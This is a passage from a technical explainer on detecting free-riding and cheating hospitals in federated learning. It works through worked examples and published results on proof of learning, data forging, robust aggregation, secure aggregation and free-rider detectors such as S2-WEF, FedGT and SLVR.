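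Preparing the data could easily cost more than either training run. An engineer who earns 2,000 dollars a week and spends ten weeks on it costs 20,000 dollars. This figure is also invented, but it would have to be almost ten times too high for the preparation to cost less than the expensive run. A free-rider still has to keep its system connected and answer in every round, so it saves little on maintenance. Someone also has to write the software that produces the fake updates, and one day of the same engineer's time costs 400 dollars, or 40 times as much as the cheaper training run.

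A hospital with prepared data and a small model would therefore usually lose money by faking its updates. Faking them to save on computing makes more sense when the images or models are very large. A hospital might also skip computation without having planned to, if its training software breaks down and the staff keep sending plausible updates because they do not want to admit it.

### Who bears the harm

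A model can look accurate and still be worse than the one the participants agreed to train. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025) describes the general view that training usually converges despite free-riders, but that they lower the model's quality and are unfair to the participants that do the work.

In Nakamura's test with one free-rider among ten participants, accuracy differed by at most 1.09 percentage points from training without free-riders. This doesn't show that the loss is negligible, because the coordinator was running a detector and excluding the updates it flagged. The largest difference was also an improvement, on census data where accuracy varied by about seven points between runs.

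If the idle hospital's patients resemble everyone else's, most of the harm falls on the honest hospitals. In the running example, the other nine have to train for about 12% more rounds to reach the same error as before. Their final model is also trained on fewer records, so it has a larger random error.

If the idle hospital's patients are unusual, they may suffer most. When the local mean is 3.0 at the nine working hospitals and 5.0 at the idle one, the idle hospital's absence moves w from 3.2 to 3.0. The squared error falls from 0.04 to zero at the working hospitals and rises from 3.24 to 4.00 at the idle one. The working hospitals have little reason to complain, because the model now fits their patients better.

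Experiments with participants that failed openly support the same conclusion. In a test with four participants on the CIFAR-10 photographs, *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2025) found that the shared model performed significantly worse on the missing participant's data. Including more participants with similar data reduced the problem. A hospital that treats rare diseases may be the only participant with data on them, so skipping its work would mainly harm its own patients and similar patients elsewhere.

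The usual tests can miss this. Stricker and colleagues found that when participants' data differ, losing a participant often makes the evaluation too optimistic. In the example, if the idle hospital also skips the evaluation, the other nine report an average squared error of zero between w and their local means, but the average over all ten is 0.40. A regulator, or a hospital that buys the finished model, would then rely on a score that leaves out the patients for whom the model works worst.

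Free-riding can also harm honest participants even when the model works well for everyone. Fraboni and colleagues point out that projects of this kind are often exclusive and that a model trained on scarce data can have high commercial value. Its owners might prefer to sell access to it than give it away. A free-rider gets a full copy without contributing anything, and can use it to compete with the other participants or try to extract information about their patients.

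## Why private data make cheating hard to detect

If all the training data were public, the other participants could catch an idle or dishonest hospital by repeating its work. Korneev and Ramon consider cheating easy to detect in that case and much harder when the data have to stay private.

### Rerunning the training on public data

The coordinator, another participant or an outside auditor could check a hospital's update by repeating the training and comparing the results. The checker would need the hospital's records, the model the hospital started from, the agreed settings and the random seed, which is the number the software uses to generate random choices such as the order of the records. In the first round of the running example, where w is 2.0, the rerun gives 0.10 if the tenth hospital's public records have a mean of 3.0, so an update of 0.30 or 0 must be wrong.

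In a method called proof of learning, the trainer logs its intermediate models and the records used to get from each one to the next, and the checker reruns only some of the steps. Suppose a hospital agreed to take 100 steps in a round but took 20 and invented the rest of its log. Rerunning one randomly chosen step has an 80% chance of exposing this, and rerunning three raises the chance to about 99%. *On the Fundamental Limits of Formally (Dis)Proving Robustness in Proof-of-Learning* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) points out that the method gives up the rigorous guarantees of cryptography to work with large neural networks.

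Two honest runs can also give slightly different results. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if we add from left to right, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 101 if we add the two small numbers first. Training software often picks the order that runs fastest on the machine at that moment.

*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much honest runs of the same training step can differ. The tests used two Nvidia graphics cards and a small network that recognises handwritten digits. On the same card, the parameters differed by about 10⁻⁸ with the usual settings and not at all when the software did its calculations in a fixed order. Between the two cards, they differed by about 10⁻⁷ with the usual settings and 10⁻⁶ with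 a fixed order. Less precise number formats, which speed up training, produced differences of up to 6 × 10⁻⁴ on a larger image network.

The checker therefore has to allow some tolerance, and the right amount is hard to choose. A checker that sees differences of 10⁻⁸ on its own card and sets the limit there would reject an honest hospital that trained on the other card. A generous limit can help a cheat, as in an attack described by Fang and colleagues, where the trainer makes its steps so small that every invented step falls within the tolerance, whatever the data. A fixed step size would prevent this attack. Rounding differences are tiny compared with the error of 0.2 in the cheating hospital's update in the example, so on public data, rerunning the training would catch any cheat that makes a real difference to the result.

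### What remains without the records

When the records are private, the coordinator has only the update to go on. The argument that this is not enough has four premises:

1. The coordinator knows which model it sent, how the hospital agreed to train it and what update came back. It does not know the records.
2. An update is compatible with honest work if the agreed training would produce it from some set of records that the hospital could plausibly hold.
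3. Such sets of records exist for a wide range of updates.
4. The coordinator has no other information about which records the hospital holds.

An update in this range is therefore not proof that the hospital cheated. In the example, an honest hospital with a mean of 5.0 sends 0.1 × (5.0 − 2.0) = 0.30, but a hospital trying to inflate the estimate might send the same value. An honest hospital with a mean of 2.0 sends 0, as does one that skips the computation. Even knowing the mean would not reveal the individual stays, since stays of 4 and 6 days have the same mean as stays of 1 and 9 days.

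The third premise has limits. An update of 40 would require an average stay of 402 days, which no one would believe. A series of updates can also be inconsistent. If the idle hospital sends 0 again in the second round, when w has reached 2.09, its update implies a mean of 2.09 instead of 2.0, although its records should not have changed. But a cheat can avoid this by inventing a mean once and calculating every update from it. With an invented mean of 2.0, it would send 0.1 × (2.0 − 2.09) = −0.009 in the second round, which takes one multiplication. The means implied by honest hospitals' updates will also vary somewhat from round to round if the hospitals train on random batches.

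The estimate in the example has one parameter, but a neural network has thousands or millions. The third premise is harder to satisfy for a network because the records have to account for the change in every parameter.

### Different records, same training step

Research on forging examines whether different records can produce the same training step. It grew out of machine unlearning, where a model's owner has to remove the influence of certain records, for example because a patient has withdrawn consent. Retraining takes a lot of computation, so the owner might leave the model as it is and edit the training log, replacing each batch that contains the patient's record with another batch that produces the same step. *zkUnlearner* (2025) calls the forgery exact if the two steps are identical and approximate if they differ by a small amount ε.

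Approximate forging is possible in principle whenever each step averages over a batch of records, as Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, prove. The average of a large batch is usually close to the average of the population, so two large batches from one population produce similar steps. The chance that a batch's step differs from the expected step by ε or more is at most

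σ² / (b × ε²)

where b is the number of records in the batch and σ² is the variance of the step that a single record would produce, added up over all parameters.

If individual stays have a variance of 4 and the step size is 0.1, then σ² = 0.1² × 4 = 0.04. With ε = 0.01, two batches of 1,000 records have at least a 36% chance of producing steps within 0.02 of each other, and two batches of 10,000 have at least a 92% chance.

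This result holds for any tolerance above zero, provided that the original and replacement records are independent draws from the same distribution and the forger can choose the batch size and collect as many records as it likes. A hospital that has agreed to train in batches of 50 cannot choose its batch size. Thudi and colleagues also tested forging on handwritten digits. They left out one example, drew random batches from the rest and kept the batch whose step was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000, the difference was about 10⁻⁶.

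*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta, 2023) comes to the opposite conclusion by requiring an exact match. A step is unforgeable if no two training samples produce the same update at that point. The paper gives conditions that guarantee this and that a checker can test efficiently on a logged model. Every logged model sampled in the experiments met them, including some that the earlier method had classed as forgeable. The two results are compatible because the earlier method allows a small error. However, small errors grew during training until the final models were noticeably different.

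Suliman and colleagues think that a checker often has to accept some error, because the original machine may not be available. They therefore compared the errors of known forging methods with the rounding differences in honest computation. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times as large as the rounding differences in the two more precise number formats, and about 100 times as large in the least precise one. A checker with a well-chosen tolerance would notice errors of either size. Replacing a single record in a large batch sometimes produced errors much closer to the rounding differences, particularly if the model already handled that record well, because such a record hardly changes the model.

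Suliman and colleagues also worked out when exact forging is possible in fully connected networks, a basic type in which every unit in a layer feeds into every unit in the next:

- With one record per batch, it is impossible. Two different records, each with a single definite label, never give the same gradient.
- With several records per batch, it is possible if d × b > h × (d + b) and the inputs can take any numerical value. Here d is the number of inputs per record, b is the batch size, and h is the number of units in the first hidden layer. For images of 784 pixels and a layer of 100 units, batches of 115 or more are large enough. There are then infinitely many ways to alter the images without changing the gradient.
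- In a network with only one layer, it is possible if b is larger than the rank of the gradient (the number of independent rows in its table of values). The forger can then change the labels as well, though the new labels may not be valid ones.
- If the forged records have to be valid, with whole pixel values from 0 to 255 and one label each, no one has found an efficient method. Suliman and colleagues suspect that there is none, even for simple models.

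Real patient records have similar restrictions, such as ages in a human range and diagnoses from a fixed list of codes.

Records that happen to forge a given step are also very rare. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove that for reasonably smooth error functions, the volume of such records shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is again the number of inputs and r is roughly the number of directions in which a record can change with little effect on the gradient. With d = 10 and r = 2, the exponent is 4, so making the tolerance ε ten times stricter reduces the limit on the volume by a factor of 10,000. A forger is very unlikely to find a suitable record among ordinary ones, so they would have to construct an unusual one. Dixit and colleagues expect an auditor could recognise such records with statistical tests on the batches.

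### Why a cheating hospital need not forge anything

All these methods of catching a forger start with the records the trainer claims to have used. A hospital in federated learning doesn't show its records to anyone, so it can cheat without forging them, as long as the coordinator can't rule out that suitable records exist.

An idle hospital that sends random numbers may well send an update that no valid scans could produce. Such an update would prove that the hospital cheated, but the coordinator would have to search through all possible scans to show that none produce it. For small greyscale images of 784 pixels with ten possible labels, there are 10 × 256⁷⁸⁴ labelled images, a number with 1,890 digits, and batches can combine them in many more ways. In the length-of-stay example, the update cannot prove cheating because honest records could produce it. With a neural network, perhaps no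 honest records could produce the update, but no one has a practical way to check.

A guarantee against forging, meaning that at most one set of records fits the update, would not solve the coordinator's problem either. The coordinator would still have to know whether the hospital holds that set. If the coordinator could reconstruct the records from the update and ask the hospital about them, the patients would already have lost their privacy.

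Forging would also be a poor way to cover up skipped computation, because the method Thudi and colleagues used calculates a gradient for every batch it tries. A hospital that tries 100 batches to justify one invented step does as much computing as it would for 100 honest steps.

### Honest outliers

The coordinator can still estimate how likely an update is. If all ten hospitals drew their patients from one population with a mean stay of 3.0 days and a variance of 4, the mean of 1,000 records would have a standard error of 0.063 days. A local mean of 5.0 days would be about 32 standard errors above the population mean, so the coordinator could be practically certain that something was wrong.

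Differences between hospitals remove most of this certainty. Suppose honest hospitals' means follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one day. About 4.6% of them are then at least two days from the average, and a group of ten honest hospitals has a 37% chance of including at least one such hospital. Korneev and Ramon's survey excludes methods that look for unusual updates, partly because an outlier can be rare but valid.

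In one test with 15 participants, *Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) compared the direction of each participant's contribution with that of the average. It scored detection with F1, which combines the share of attackers found with the share of accusations that are correct, and equals 1 if there are no mistakes. With one attacker, the score on a standard set of photographs was 1.00 when the participants had similar data and 0.61 when they did not. With seven attackers, the scores were 1.00 and 0.38.

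On skin images with real differences between participants, the same method still scored 1.00 with one attacker and 0.68 with seven. So whether heterogeneous data hide an attacker depends on how the honest participants' data differ.

### Masks, noise and legal limits

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that most methods for detecting cheating depend on, as Xhemrishi and colleagues point out. In the first round of the example, nine honest updates of 0.10 and a false one of 0.30 add up to 1.20. Ten honest hospitals with a mean of 3.2 days would produce the same sum. If the tenth hospital is idle, the sum is 0.90, which ten honest hospitals with a mean of 2.9 days would also produce.

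Even an absurd value can look believable once it is added to the others. If the tenth hospital sends 4.0, its update implies an average stay of 42 days. But the sum, 4.9, implies an average of 6.9 days across all ten hospitals, which is high but possible. Even if the coordinator becomes suspicious, it cannot tell which hospital is responsible.

How much differential privacy hides depends on whom it protects. Suppose each hospital has 1,000 records, no stay exceeds 30 days, and each hospital adds noise with a standard deviation five times the largest change the noise must hide. For a single round, this gives an ε of about 1 at δ = 0.00001.

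To protect individual patients, the noise has to hide the effect of one record. Changing one record shifts the hospital's mean by at most 0.03 days and its update by at most 0.003, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.015. The cheat that sends 0.30 instead of 0.10 is off by 13 times the standard deviation and remains visible. A hospital that pretends its mean is 3.1 instead of 3.0 changes its update by only 0.01, which the noise hides.

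Waiting for more rounds does not help the coordinator much. Averaging 50 updates reduces the noise to about a seventh, but keeping the same overall privacy guarantee over 50 rounds requires about seven times as much noise in each round.

If the noise has to hide everything a hospital holds, it must cover a change of up to 3 in the update, which requires a standard deviation of 15. That much noise would conceal almost any cheating, but it would also ruin the estimate, because the average of ten updates would have noise with a standard deviation of about 4.7, compared with an honest step of 0.10. A small group of hospitals is therefore more likely to use the weaker protection, which hides only small shifts.

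Noise also complicates a rerun, because the checker needs the seed that generated the noise to reproduce a noisy update. Anyone who has that seed can subtract the noise and recover the original update.

The remaining option is to inspect the records, which the law can restrict. Korneev and Ramon mention the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as one reason access to data is limited, along with individuals' interest in privacy and companies' interest in their intellectual property. These limits don't necessarily rule out every inspection, but they make it difficult for a coordinator to demand the records whenever an update looks odd. A hospital that is cheating could also use patient confidentiality as an excuse to refuse.

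### Sending an auditor to the hospital

Institutions could let a trusted auditor inspect the records and rerun the training on site. The auditor would report only whether the result matched the submitted one, so neither the coordinator nor the other hospitals would see any patient data.

This addresses much of the problem. Working on the hospital's own machine also solves the rounding problem, provided the hospital kept its software unchanged and trained with a fixed order of calculations. Any difference in the results would then be suspicious. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes a way to control such differences between the trainer's and the auditor's graphics processors. This would allow more organisations to act as auditors, but it is less useful for a hospital whose records cannot leave the building.

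The auditor also needs to know what the hospital sent. With secure aggregation, the coordinator has only a masked message, so a dishonest hospital could show the auditor an honest update that it never submitted. To catch this, the coordinator would have to keep the masked message, and the auditor would need the masks to recover the update. Two hospitals share each mask, so the auditor could ask the partner hospital to confirm it.

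The records must also be the ones the hospital had when it trained. Hospital databases change every day, so the hospital has to keep a copy from the time of training. If it can choose that copy later, it could forge it. Suliman and colleagues' work suggests that, for a large neural network, the hospital would struggle to find valid records that match an invented update. For an average length of stay, it could add two days to every stay in the copy. Fixing the records in advance, for example with a cryptographic commitment, would prevent the hospital from choosing the copy later.

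Detection also depends on how often the auditor visits. If the auditor reruns one randomly chosen round out of 50, a hospital that cheats in every round will be caught, but one that cheats in a single round has a 2% chance of being caught. Each visit also takes staff time and requires access to the hospital's systems.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that model owners can prove how they handled data only by using a procedure designed for outsiders to check. Hospitals would therefore have to agree on logs, seeds, stored copies and access before training starts. An auditor could then rerun selected rounds and reliably detect skipped computation and altered updates in them. But if a hospital had falsified its patients' lengths of stay before training, the rerun would reproduce its update exactly and so would not reveal the false data.

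## Detecting cheats from the updates they send

Most proposed defences rely on the updates participants send instead of on-site audits. They compare the updates with one another or test how much the updates improve the model. These methods can identify an unusual hospital but cannot prove that it cheated.

### Medians and other robust rules

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. Suppose five hospitals start from w = 2.0 and take one step of size 0.1, as in the earlier examples. Four are honest and have local means of 2.7, 2.9, 3.0 and 3.4 days, so they send 0.07, 0.09, 0.10 and 0.14. The fifth pretends that its patients stay 8 days on average and sends 0.60.

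- **Plain averaging** gives 1.00/5 = 0.20, twice the honest average of 0.10. If the cheat kept this up, w would settle at 4.0.
- **The median** is the middle value, 0.10.
- **A trimmed mean** drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Here it gives (0.09 + 0.10 + 0.14)/3 = 0.11.
- **Krum** adopts the update that lies closest to its neighbours. With five updates and one expected cheat, it adds up each update's squared distances to the two nearest others. The lowest total is 0.01² + 0.02² = 0.0005, for the update of 0.09, and the cheat's total is 0.46.

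In a neural network, the median and the trimmed mean work on each parameter separately, while Krum compares whole updates.

All three rules remove most of the false update's effect here because the honest updates are close together. Whatever the fifth hospital sends, the median stays between 0.09 and 0.10. But if the honest means were 1.0, 2.0, 4.0 and 5.0, which also average 3.0, the fifth hospital could move the final estimate anywhere from 2.0 to 4.0 days. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) lists all three rules among the methods that rely heavily on honest participants having similar data.

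*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) measured this effect in a related setting, where several auditors jointly estimate a model's demographic parity gap and some of them lie. As the honest auditors' data diverged, the median's error grew to as much as 0.25 and the trimmed mean's to 0.21. Similarly, in the fairness attacks described earlier, robust rules failed against two malicious participants once the data differed.

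### The honest hospital with unusual patients

Now suppose that nobody cheats. Nine hospitals each have a mean of 3.0 days, and the tenth, which has sicker patients, has a mean of 5.0. Plain averaging settles at 3.2. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all settle at 3.0, so the tenth hospital's real patients have no more effect on the result than invented ones would.

A better rule cannot solve this problem, because an honest hospital and a cheat can send the same updates. The right answer is 3.2 days if the tenth hospital is honest and 3.0 if it invented its mean. Any rule gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong by at least 0.1 days in one of them. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) proves a general limit with a similar construction, in which two training problems have different solutions but a robust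 rule gives the same result for both.

Some methods make the updates more alike before applying a robust rule. Bucketing averages them in small random groups, and nearest neighbour mixing replaces each update with the average of those closest to it. According to *ProDiGy* (2025), nearest neighbour mixing improves robustness more but takes more computation. Neither method necessarily helps a single unusual hospital. If bucketing pairs up the ten hospitals, the unusual hospital's pair averages 0.20 and the other four pairs each average 0.10, so the median is still 0.10.

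Mixing can also reduce the share of malicious participants that a rule withstands, as *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) notes. The paper cites a result that nearest neighbour mixing improves robustness when the malicious share is below κ/(8 + 9κ), where κ is larger for less robust rules. This limit is always below one ninth, so a single cheat exceeds it in a group of nine or fewer.

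Limits on the size of updates can also exclude honest newcomers. In *SLVR*, Choi, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 participants that held handwritten digits, then added others with photographs of house numbers. Two methods that set their limit from a fixed collection of handwritten digits rejected every update from the participants with house numbers. Choi and colleagues compare these newcomers to specialised clinics, or hospitals from another region, that join an existing group.

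### Recognising a hospital that does not train

Robust rules do little about skipped computation, because an idle hospital has no reason to send an extreme value. In the second round of the running example, an idle hospital that repeats the latest change in the shared model sends 0.10, while the honest hospitals send 0.09. Even if a median ignores that value, the idle hospital still receives the finished model.

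Researchers have therefore built separate detectors for free-riders. Nakamura of Fujitsu compares several of them. Some, including the one Lin and colleagues proposed in 2019, must first be trained on updates from participants known to be honest. Others need a test dataset at the coordinator. WEF-defense needs neither, but each participant has to submit an extra table with its update.

This table is the weight evolving frequency matrix, or WEF matrix. It covers the parameters in the network's second-to-last layer and records how often each one changed by more than the layer's average during local training. Suppose the layer has four parameters and a hospital takes three steps:

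| Step | Size of the four changes | Average | Parameters that get a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.2 | first |
| 2 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 | first and second |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.2 | third |

The matrix then contains the counts 2, 1, 1 and 0. A hospital that fakes only a final update has no intermediate steps to count. In the simplest forgery, every entry is either 0 or 3.

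WEF-defense adds up each participant's matrices over all rounds and looks for totals that differ from the rest. Honest work in early rounds can therefore hide that a participant later stopped training. When Nakamura had 30% of participants stop training after two rounds, WEF-defense's F1 scores on handwritten digits ranged from 0.17 to 0.41, depending on the type of fake update and how the data were divided.

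Using only the current round's matrices improved many of these scores, but it often still missed updates that copied recent changes in the shared model. In Nakamura's main tests, this version scored 0 against such copies on census records and on the CIFAR-10 photographs when participants' data differed. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs with 100 classes, it did about as well as Nakamura's own method.

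### How S2-WEF works

Nakamura's method, S2-WEF, uses the fact that the coordinator already has every shared model that a free-rider could copy. In each round, it goes through these steps:

1. The coordinator builds the matrix it would expect from a copying free-rider. It compares the two latest shared models, finds the parameters that changed by more than average, and gives those the highest possible count and all others zero.
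2. It calculates a similarity score for each participant, which is high if the submitted matrix closely resembles the simulated one.
3. It calculates a deviation score, which measures how much the matrix differs from the other participants' matrices.
4. It sorts the participants into two clusters by these scores. If the clusters are not clearly separate, it accuses no one. Otherwise, the cluster further from the typical participant becomes the suspicious one.
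5. It takes a vote. If at least half the members of the suspicious cluster exceed the threshold for similarity, or at least half exceed the one for deviation, it labels the whole cluster as free-riders and leaves their updates out of that round's average.

The two scores detect different kinds of fake updates. On the census records, the deviation score alone detected every update made by adding noise to the shared model but none made by a more elaborate form of copying. The similarity score alone detected 99.6% of those copies but none of the noisy updates.

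The main tests had ten participants, one of which stopped training from the third round on. Nakamura tested all 40 combinations of four datasets, two ways of dividing the data and five types of fake update, running each with five random seeds. The mean F1 score was at least 0.90 in 39 of the combinations.

The exception was a score of 0.861 on census records with heterogeneous data. In one of the five runs, an honest participant's matrix happened to resemble the simulated one, so the coordinator wrongly accused that participant. The 40 settings are also not fully independent. On the digits, for example, the mean scores were the same to three decimals for all five types of fake update.

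S2-WEF also caught every fake update on both sets of photographs with groups of 5 to 50 participants, and its F1 score was at least 0.979. However, none of the five types of fake came from partial training, so these results do not cover a hospital that makes one pass over its data instead of five.

### Accusations in an honest group

Nakamura also ran S2-WEF without any free-riders. The false-positive rate was 0.088 on the census records and 0.097 on CIFAR-10. The paper does not define this rate. It could be the share of rounds with a false accusation or the share of checks on honest participants that result in one.

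Another result in the paper indicates that the false-accusation rate of 0.004 Nakamura reports is per check rather than per round. In a CIFAR-10 test with one free-rider, a simple version of the similarity score caught all 78 fake updates over 80 rounds, and 96.4% of its accusations were correct, which implies about three false accusations. The test included 80 × 10 − 78 = 722 checks on honest participants, so the rate per check was 3/722, or about 0.004. The rate per round would have been 3/80, or about 0.04.

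If the rate without free-riders also counts individual checks, the totals for a whole run are:

- on the census records, 50 rounds × 10 participants × 0.088 = 44 false accusations
- on CIFAR-10, 80 rounds × 10 participants × 0.097 = about 78 false accusations

That is nearly one false accusation per round in a group where everyone is honest. With one free-rider among the ten, Nakamura's reported precision implies only about five false accusations per run on the census records and three on CIFAR-10. A real free-rider probably stands out so clearly that the honest participants look alike by comparison.

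The voting rule may explain some of the false accusations. The deviation threshold is the highest deviation score in the round minus a small margin, so the participant with the highest score always exceeds it. If that participant is alone in the suspicious cluster, the vote always goes against it. An honest hospital with unusual patients could easily end up in this position.

The share of accusations that are correct therefore depends on how common free-riders are. Suppose ten groups train as in the CIFAR-10 test and only one contains a free-rider. That group produces 78 correct accusations and about three false ones, while the other nine produce about 700 false ones. Only about 10% of all accusations are correct.

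It might help if the coordinator waited for repeated accusations. If false accusations were spread evenly, each honest participant would get about eight in 80 rounds, compared with 78 for the free-rider. But Nakamura does not report how they were spread, and one unusual hospital might get most of them. A coordinator that waits would also miss a hospital that skips only a few rounds.

A false accusation does little harm to the model. When there were no free-riders, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.3% with no detector and 90.1% with S2-WEF. Accused participants still receive the shared model, but a false accusation could do much more harm to a hospital if the contract penalised every participant accused.

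### What S2-WEF requires

S2-WEF needs an honest coordinator that can see every update, so it can't be used with ordinary secure aggregation. It also assumes that free-riders are a minority and that all participants use the same neural network architecture.

Its main evidence is the WEF matrix that each hospital, honest or not, calculates for itself, and the coordinator cannot check that the counts come from real training steps. Nakamura acknowledges that a participant could learn to produce convincing matrices during its honest rounds. As a partial remedy, the coordinator could make forgery harder by varying which layer the matrix has to cover.

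*Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) tests a different kind of free-rider, which has very little data and duplicates it to match the average dataset size. This participant does train, so a check for missing training steps might not catch it. The paper's method scores each participant's contribution from its update, without test data or participants' own reports, and flags unusually low or high scores. With one such free-rider among five participants, the method worked well later in training but occasionally flagged the wrong participant early on.

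### Testing groups instead of individuals

With secure aggregation, the coordinator can test the sum of several updates but not individual updates. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) borrows a method from medical testing, where laboratories pool samples so they can run fewer tests. It puts participants in overlapping groups, and the coordinator learns only each group's combined model. The coordinator tests these models and uses the pattern of results to work out which participants are likely to be malicious.

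The FedGT paper gives a small example with five participants, which we'll call hospitals A to E. One group contains A, B and D, and the other contains B, C and E. If D cheats and the tests are accurate, only the first group fails. The second group's result clears B, C and E, which leaves A and D as suspects. If B cheats, both groups fail and no one is cleared, so FedGT flags all five. A practical design needs more groups, chosen so that a few cheats are unlikely to contaminate all of them.

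The overlap reduces privacy somewhat, because the coordinator can add and subtract the group sums. Xhemrishi and colleagues measure the loss by the smallest number of updates that any such combination contains. In the example this number is three, so the hospitals have the same privacy as in secure aggregation among three participants.

The calculation has to include every sum the coordinator receives. If the coordinator also learned the sum of all five updates in the same round, it could add the two group sums and subtract the total to get B's exact update.

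Xhemrishi and colleagues later combined FedGT with Quality Inference, a method that scores contributions. The coordinator compares how much different groups improve the model, both within a round and between neighbouring rounds. Members of the better group gain a point, and members of the worse group lose one. Members also lose a point if their group doesn't improve the model. After many comparisons, participants that were often in poor groups have low scores.

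In the 15-participant test mentioned earlier, the attackers shifted all their training labels by one class. The table shows the mean F1 scores of these methods over ten runs. "Different data" means photographs that the researchers divided unevenly.

| Data | Attackers | FedGT, best single round | FedGT, all rounds | Combined method, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, similar data | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
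| Photographs, similar data | 7 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Photographs, different data | 1 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Photographs, different data | 7 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Skin images | 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Skin images | 7 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.91 |

FedGT's average score of 0.30 for a single attacker comes from very uneven results. The standard deviation was 0.46, as we would expect if FedGT identified the attacker perfectly in three of the ten runs and missed it completely in the other seven. The combined method did better but also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.36 in the same setting.

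The coordinator needs outside test data for these comparisons, and hospitals may not have any that represent all their patients. Testing in every round also creates a privacy problem that Xhemrishi and colleagues leave unsolved. Late in training, a participant's model hardly changes from one round to the next, so the coordinator might combine sums from different rounds to isolate that model.

*SMTFL* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) puts participants in groups of three and changes the groups' membership over time. Members hide their updates from one another, and the coordinator sees only the group's total. If that total makes the shared model worse, all three members get a bad mark, and a participant with too many bad marks has to leave. When a group splits a member's update into two shares, the other two members would both have to collude with the coordinator to expose it.

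Zhao and colleagues report that they located more than 95% of malicious participants and wrongly flagged at most 5% of honest ones. If errors were independent, a 5% error rate would mean a 40% chance of excluding at least one hospital from a group of ten honest ones. Zhao and colleagues also mention participants that skip training and return a slightly altered model to save computation. Such an update barely affects the model's performance, so a test that looks for a drop in performance would probably miss it.

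### Checks on hidden updates

Secure multi-party computation lets several servers calculate a result from data that none of them can read. A participant splits its update into random-looking shares and sends one to each server. The servers can then check each update separately, which avoids the ambiguity of group sums.

In *AlphaFL* (Jiang, Zarezadeh and colleagues, 2025), two servers compare the size, or norm, of each update with a limit they calculate from the participants' updates, and add up only the updates that pass. Each share of an update carries a cryptographic tag, so an honest server can detect if the other one alters the data. When no server colludes with a participant, the protocol takes 25% to 79% longer than Elsa, an earlier protocol that protects less against dishonest servers.

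AlphaFL reveals only the final sum, so the limit and which updates failed stay secret. This protects privacy but makes it hard to hold anyone to account, because the other participants do not learn who sent an oversized update, and an honest hospital does not learn that the servers rejected its update.

A size check cannot recognise every harmful update. Suppose the limit is one and a half times the median size, or 0.15 in the first round of the running example. The servers reject an update of 0.30, whether it comes from a cheat or from an honest hospital with sicker patients. They accept an update of −0.10, which pushes the estimate the wrong way, and an update of zero from an idle hospital. Jiang and colleagues also cite research in which backdoors for rare inputs survived norm checks for a long time.

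Servers can also apply robust rules to updates they cannot read. *AegisFL* (Chen, Qu and Xu, 2024) computes on encrypted updates and can switch between rules, because no single rule works best for every attack and every kind of data. It needs two servers that do not collude and a trusted organisation to distribute the keys.

*Giskard* (2026) calculates a median from encrypted updates. The median resisted strong attacks when participants' data differed moderately. Another rule worked better when the data differed severely, but it required too much computation to run on encrypted updates. Encryption therefore removes the conflict between detecting cheats and protecting privacy, but honest participants with unusual data remain a problem.

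### Testing an update on other hospitals' patients

SLVR, a method by Choi and colleagues, tests each update on other participants' private data. Every participant sends secret shares of its update and of a small random sample of its records to a group of servers. To check one participant, the servers pick others at random and measure how much the participant's update improves the model's accuracy on their samples. They drop the highest and lowest scores and average the rest. The updates with the best averages count towards the shared model if they also pass a norm check.

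Choi and colleagues tested SLVR with 100 participants, ten of them malicious. Against simple attacks, it did about as well as norm checks and similar methods. When the attackers adapted to the defence, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73% with SLVR and at most 29% with the other methods. On the house-number dataset, it was 84% with SLVR and at most 43% with the others. The test allowed malicious participants to give each other perfect scores and honest participants the worst possible ones.

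The servers learn nothing about individual updates or records as long as most of the servers are honest. SLVR does not address what the finished model reveals. Hospitals would also have to send shares of real patient records off-site, and some data protection officers might object even though no single server can read the records.

With ten participants and a moderate-sized image model, the accuracy check took about 4 minutes per round on a simulated local network and 35 minutes on a simulated wide-area network. Fifty rounds on the wide-area network would take about 29 hours. Each sample contained only ten records, so one more correct prediction raises the measured accuracy by ten percentage points.

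SLVR also excludes a fixed share of participants in every round. If ten hospitals expect one cheat, the servers drop the lowest-scoring update each time, even when all ten are honest. Suppose one hospital has sicker patients than the rest. Once the model fits the other nine well, that hospital's updates make it worse for them, so it is likely to be dropped most often.

SLVR adapted well when 20 participants with images of house numbers joined the group, because they also supplied test records used to score updates. A single specialist hospital would have less influence on the scores. Its update might help only its own patients, and an average that leaves out extreme scores would then discard the good score from its test records.

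### Which methods catch which cheat

These methods mostly catch updates that are extreme, damage accuracy or were produced without training. The table shows how each method applies to participants who want to bias the result or skip computation. Where no experiment covers a case, the entry is based on how the method works.

| Method | Biased result | Skipped computation |
|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean, Krum | Limits large shifts, but not those within the honest range | Does not identify idle participants |
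| S2-WEF | Not designed for it | Catches invented updates; untested on partial training |
| Group tests | Catch it if it affects what the coordinator tests | Might catch it if idle members noticeably slow their group |
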